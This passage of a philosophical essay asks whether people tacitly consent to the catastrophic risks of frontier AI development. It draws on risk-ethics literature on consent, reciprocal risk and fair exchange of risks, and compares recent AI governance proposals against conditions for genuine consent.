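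The compensation would also have to be very large. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at more than $13 million. Economists base such values mainly on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, which is close to Starr's reasoning. At that rate, a 2% risk of death is worth about $260,000 a person, or $88 trillion for the whole American population, nearly three times what the US economy produces in a year. Even this is probably too low, because people want proportionately more money to accept large risks than small ones, and the total leaves out the rest of the world and future generations. Companies may one day create that much wealth with AI, but they have not paid it to the people they endanger or asked them whether it would be enough.

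Finally, Starr needed a historical record, and there isn't one for human extinction. A society can learn from its road deaths and decide to reduce them, so its present death rate may be imperfect evidence of what it will tolerate. But people who look back for past human extinctions will always count zero, no matter how great the danger was, because they wouldn't exist if one had happened. They can't have adjusted the risk by trial and error to a level they like, since the first error would have killed everyone.

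A defender might answer that people have a different kind of record, having lived with the threat of nuclear war for about eighty years. This is the best precedent for living with a catastrophic technological risk, and most people did go on with their lives. But many of them didn't accept the threat. In June 1982 about a million people marched through New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. Most of them presumably went back to work the following Monday, so anyone who infers acceptance from carrying on as usual would have to say that the marchers accepted the arms race too.

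## Whether rejecting tacit consent would rule out all risky technology

If going back to work didn't show that the marchers of 1982 accepted the arms race, a defender of AI development may ask how using the roads could show that they accepted the danger of other people's driving. They hadn't expressly agreed to that danger either, yet hardly anyone thinks that careful drivers wronged them by driving past.

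This objection is troublesome because it doesn't depend on any claim about AI. Critics of tacit consent seem to believe that nobody may endanger another person without her consent, and that living with a technology isn't consent to its dangers. Together these beliefs imply that every driver wrongs every pedestrian, and that nobody may run a power station or fly a plane over a town. That can't be right, so the critics have to give up one of these beliefs. They must then accept either that residents consent to the risks of AI by living with it, or that developers don't need their consent.

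The last step doesn't follow, because someone can think that some risks require consent and others don't. But the critics then need to explain which risks people may impose without asking, and their explanation shouldn't favour cars over AI just because we are used to cars.

### A veto for each person

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes what would happen if every risk needed actual consent. You could stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, because the smoke harms my health. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) calls the result "a society of stalemates".

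Even a very popular project would fail. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults wants a new bus route, and each of them is 99.9% likely to accept the slight extra danger on the roads. If they decide independently, the chance that all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. On average only ten people would object, but any one of them could block the route.

Informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This works in medicine because a patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent her neighbour from having one. Häggström reports that Hansson later posed a dilemma for engineering. Giving everyone a veto in effect forbids large projects, but it is wrong to call anything less informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

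The dilemma is awkward for both critics and defenders of AI development. Defenders can use it to show that critics shouldn't demand everyone's informed consent. But defenders also want to claim that residents have already consented, which is hard to maintain when residents have no right to opt out.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, finds differences between the two fields that are unrelated to the number of people involved. Medicine has one main aim, health, which few people dispute, and a patient who goes to a surgeon has already accepted the basic ideas of medicine. Technology has many aims. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, saw no need for what they called "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A consent form that covered only the radiation would have missed much of their objection. Estimates of technological risk also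 vary more, because experts must make assumptions about how people will use a device and what might make it fail.

Asveld concludes that technology needs wider debate than medicine does, but that one person's answer should be less decisive. The reasoning is that a patient decides only whether a risk is worth taking, and she is the authority on that, whereas a layperson judging a technology must partly estimate how big the risk is, which an expert may do better. For frontier AI, this is a good reason not to treat the woman's estimate of the danger as final, but it does not make a developer's estimate final either. She may also still know best whether a given chance of catastrophe is worth taking.

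### A project that nobody can opt out of

Häggström suggests that the closest comparison to very powerful AI may be geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers three kinds of consent to such a project and finds serious problems with each.

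Express consent would be the most direct, but nobody could ask everyone on Earth, let alone people who aren't born yet. It is also hard to see how people's answers could be voluntary if they can't opt out. With implied consent, as Wong uses the term, we infer that people accept a project because they accepted something similar, as Starr did with accident records. This assumes that people apply the same values to every part of life and never change them. It also gives a lot of power to whoever claims to know the correct measure of risk, since that expert could work out what everybody consents to without asking them. Hypothetical consent is the easiest to obtain, but geoengineering would reshape the conditions in which people live, so planners would have to know what everyone thinks a good life is, and people reasonably disagree about that.

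Wong doesn't conclude that geoengineering would be wrong. People who insist on express consent tend to assume a participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if those subject to it have taken part in discussing it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. Wong thinks we must decide what political order we want before we can choose between the kinds of consent.

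AI developers can take some comfort from this, because it means "nobody asked me" doesn't settle the matter. But the version Wong discusses for people who don't want to rely on express consent requires legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No such institution has approved frontier AI. Wong also distinguishes a project's legitimacy from the moral justification for imposing its risks on a particular person, and mainly discusses legitimacy. The woman in the house could accept that a project was legitimate and still ask why she should have to bear the risk.

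Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, hold that consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. A developer could say the same about AI. That would be a more straightforward argument than tacit consent, because anyone who wants to override a refusal has to admit that somebody refused and give good enough reasons for going ahead anyway.

Häggström agrees that individual informed consent doesn't suit projects of this size, but he says the AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would take election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who know a good deal about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. He expects the companies to transform every part of society even if they avoid a catastrophe, so he thinks it is, on the face of it, unjust for them to proceed without asking the public.

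An ordinary election wouldn't be enough. Asveld observes that a single vote is a poor way to express opinions on many issues at once, and a voter who cares about both hospitals and AI may have to choose between them. But even a perfect election wouldn't produce consent from the people who lost it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) discuss software that helps to decide such things as who gets a loan or goes free before trial. They think consent can justify using it only when little is at stake, because only then can people reasonably go without the service. For more important decisions, they are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, which gives everyone equal influence over the decision but doesn't require the losers to agree with it.

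### Risks that people impose on one another

Critics of tacit consent still need to say which risks are acceptable when nobody has consented. One answer comes from accident law, where Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, distinguishes reciprocal risks from nonreciprocal ones. Two pilots who fly near each other create a reciprocal risk, because each endangers the other about equally. If they collide and neither was careless, neither owes the other anything. A family asleep under the flight path faces a nonreciprocal risk, because it doesn't endanger the planes. If one crashes into the house, the family has a right to compensation however well the pilot was flying.

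This distinction rests on the idea that each of us has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. We have to put up with the dangers we all create for one another in roughly equal measure. Someone who creates a greater or different danger should normally pay for the harm it does.

Local circumstances can therefore matter a lot. In Rylands v Fletcher, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the mine posed no similar danger to the reservoir's owner. The legal scholar George Fletcher thinks the court would have decided differently in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common.

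Ordinary driving passes this test. The woman endangers other drivers about as much as they endanger her, so we don't need tacit consent to explain why a careful driver owes her nothing after an accident. A careless driver owes her compensation because he has added to the danger they share. The test works less well for a man who goes everywhere on foot, since he poses little danger to drivers in return.

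The chemical works upstream of the village fails the test, because the villagers can't expose the owners to the same risk. Fletcher would still let it operate, but the owners would have to compensate anyone they poison. He says society may often need to distribute risk unequally, and he calls compensation "a surrogate" for the security the victims have lost.

Frontier AI fails this test too, since the people at risk pose no comparable danger to the companies. But compensation may be worthless here, because a catastrophe could leave nobody to pay or collect it. If compensation is what makes it fair to let the chemical works operate, it can't do the same for a danger that would kill everyone. This conclusion seems to follow from Fletcher's reasoning, although he doesn't draw it himself and was asking who should bear the cost of an accident after it has happened.

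A developer might reply that the risk is reciprocal because AI companies endanger one another. This could mean OpenAI has no claim against Anthropic, just as one reckless driver may have no claim against another, but it doesn't affect what either company owes the woman.

The developer might also say that it has no choice, because a rival will build the dangerous model if it doesn't. Fletcher discusses a taxi driver whom a court excused for leaping from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians to escape a gunman. Fletcher stresses that excusing someone doesn't mean he had a right to do what he did, and in principle it leaves the victim's right untouched. He also thinks this excuse will seldom help people who do blasting or crop dusting, since they usually choose the work and know the risks. AI developers are more like them than like the taxi driver.

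Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, offers developers more help. Slavny finds no compelling moral reason to base liability on whether a risk is reciprocal, and argues that we should look instead at who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. If AI leads to cheap medicine for everyone, a developer can claim that its victims also benefited. But the developer could have avoided the risk by not training the model, while the woman couldn't avoid it at all.

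### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own answer would permit more than Fletcher's distinction. He assumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. He then proposes a rule, looks for a case where it fails, and revises the rule.

Hansson allows people to exchange risks. You may drive near me if I may drive near you, provided that we both gain more from this arrangement than we lose. Both of us have to gain, because otherwise a factory could endanger its neighbours to enrich people who live elsewhere. But if every single risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, Hansson could forbid a stranger from driving through Stockholm, because he gets nothing out of that drive.

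People also exchange risks of different kinds. A factory near your home might make a product you never use, while a distant factory makes one you do. If some of the people living near the distant factory buy the product made near you, you and they each bear a risk that benefits the other. Hansson therefore widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk.

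Finally, Hansson imagines a society in which the upper class is safe and the lower class does all the dangerous work but is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The system works to everyone's advantage, but it is plainly unfair. He therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that everyone it exposes to risk gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson's rule doesn't require anyone to have agreed to anything. It also differs from the principle of fair play, which was about what Jones owed his neighbours for the water, because it is about what they would have to offer him before they used the dynamite. They would need to justify exposing Jones in particular, even if the blasting was worthwhile overall. Hansson says that even a justified risk only overrides the right not to be put at risk and doesn't cancel it, so the neighbours should presumably still warn Jones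 before blasting.

The man who never drives is no longer a problem, because ambulances and delivery vans serve him too. The chemical works may also be acceptable if the villagers benefit enough from the wider system, for example through medicines made in factories near other people's villages. But if the government put every chemical works beside a poor village and all the profits went to the capital, the villagers would have a good complaint.

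Hansson's rule is the easiest for a defender of frontier AI to satisfy. Suppose the woman is 40 and can expect to live another 45 years. A 2% chance of an immediate catastrophe would shorten her life by about 0.9 years on average. She would still come out ahead if AI added more than 11 months to her life in the event that no catastrophe occurred. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would have to add more than five years. Neither figure seems absurd if AI improves medicine as much as its developers hope.

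However, nobody knows that the risk is 2%, or even 10%. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. He also thinks averages are a better guide to some risks than to others. A seat-belt law reliably saves lives because there are so many accidents that the results stay close to the average. A nuclear war would be too rare for that, and so would an AI catastrophe.

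The farmer's neighbour faces the same risk as the woman, but nobody has arranged for him to receive the new medicines. Without them he would be worse off than the lower class in Hansson's example, who gained a little. His past gains from technology, such as vaccination against smallpox, are not enough to justify the new risk. If past benefits could justify any new risk, the rule would allow a machine with an even chance of killing everyone. The test should be whether the system would still work to his advantage once frontier AI was part of it.

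Frontier AI could meet Hansson's standard, though nobody has yet shown that it does. A developer would need good evidence that the risk was low and a credible plan for sharing the benefits. So critics of tacit consent don't have to forbid all risky technology, or even all frontier AI.

A fair exchange also wouldn't settle who has the right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of someone who is good with money and has a friend who spends impulsively. He would manage her savings better than she does, but that doesn't entitle him to do so. Similarly, even if the AI gamble would be good for the woman, it doesn't follow that a company may take it on her behalf.

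### What real tacit consent would need

People can tacitly consent to the risks of a technology under the right conditions. Suppose a city tries out driverless buses on one route. A notice at every stop names the company that runs them, explains that nobody is sure yet how safe they are, and says that anyone who boards accepts the risk of an accident. An ordinary bus follows five minutes later, and passengers can get off whenever they like. A man who reads the notice and boards has tacitly consented to the risk. Pedestrians have not consented, so the risk to them would still have to pass a test such as Hansson's.

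The passenger has five things that a resident would need in order to consent tacitly to the risks of AI:

1. Notice that doing or not doing something will count as agreement.
2. Stated terms, including what is known about the size of the risk.
3. An identified recipient, who gains permission to impose the risk.
4. A way to refuse at a cost that she can bear.
5. A way to withdraw later.

Governments and companies could do much to meet the first three conditions by writing to every household. Giving people a way to refuse is much harder. The man at the bus stop can refuse by waiting five minutes, and the driverless bus then leaves without him. If the woman refuses, either the project stops for everyone or it continues and she still faces the risk, which is Hansson's dilemma. She would also have to withdraw before people lost control of a model.

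In practice, then, people can refuse such a risk only by acting together. Several proposals and agreements from 2025 and 2026 would help them do that, or at least learn about the risks they might refuse.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

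The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the same month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks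 and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

| Measure | Notice and terms | Recipient | Refusal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Scientific agreement about safety before any work begins | Not named | The ban stays until the public supports lifting it | Not covered |
| White House accord | Auditors' findings, if the companies publish them | Six named companies | None for residents | None for residents |
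| Amodei's proposed law | Risk assessments and test results, if the companies publish them | The companies that the law covers | The government could block a training run | The government could block the next run |
| Burnham's proposed compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Would depend on the final text | Not among its announced subjects | Not among its announced subjects |

Residents wouldn't learn from any of these measures that something they do will count as agreement, so the measures supply at most part of the notice that tacit consent requires. If tacit consent works, people who do nothing have accepted the risk, whereas under the superintelligence statement their silence would leave the ban in place. The statement doesn't specify how public support would be measured, or whether people in every country would count.

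Amodei's proposal comes closest to giving people a way to refuse. The waiting period could work like the chairman's pause for objections at the board meeting, provided that companies told the public what they were about to do. But only the government could object, and it might choose not to if it wanted to win an AI race. The woman in Nairobi would also have had no part in electing that government.

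Burnham's compact might do more for her, since it is meant to be international. Britain plans to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027. Kenya isn't in the G20, although the African Union is, so she would have at most a small and indirect say in what one delegation accepted.
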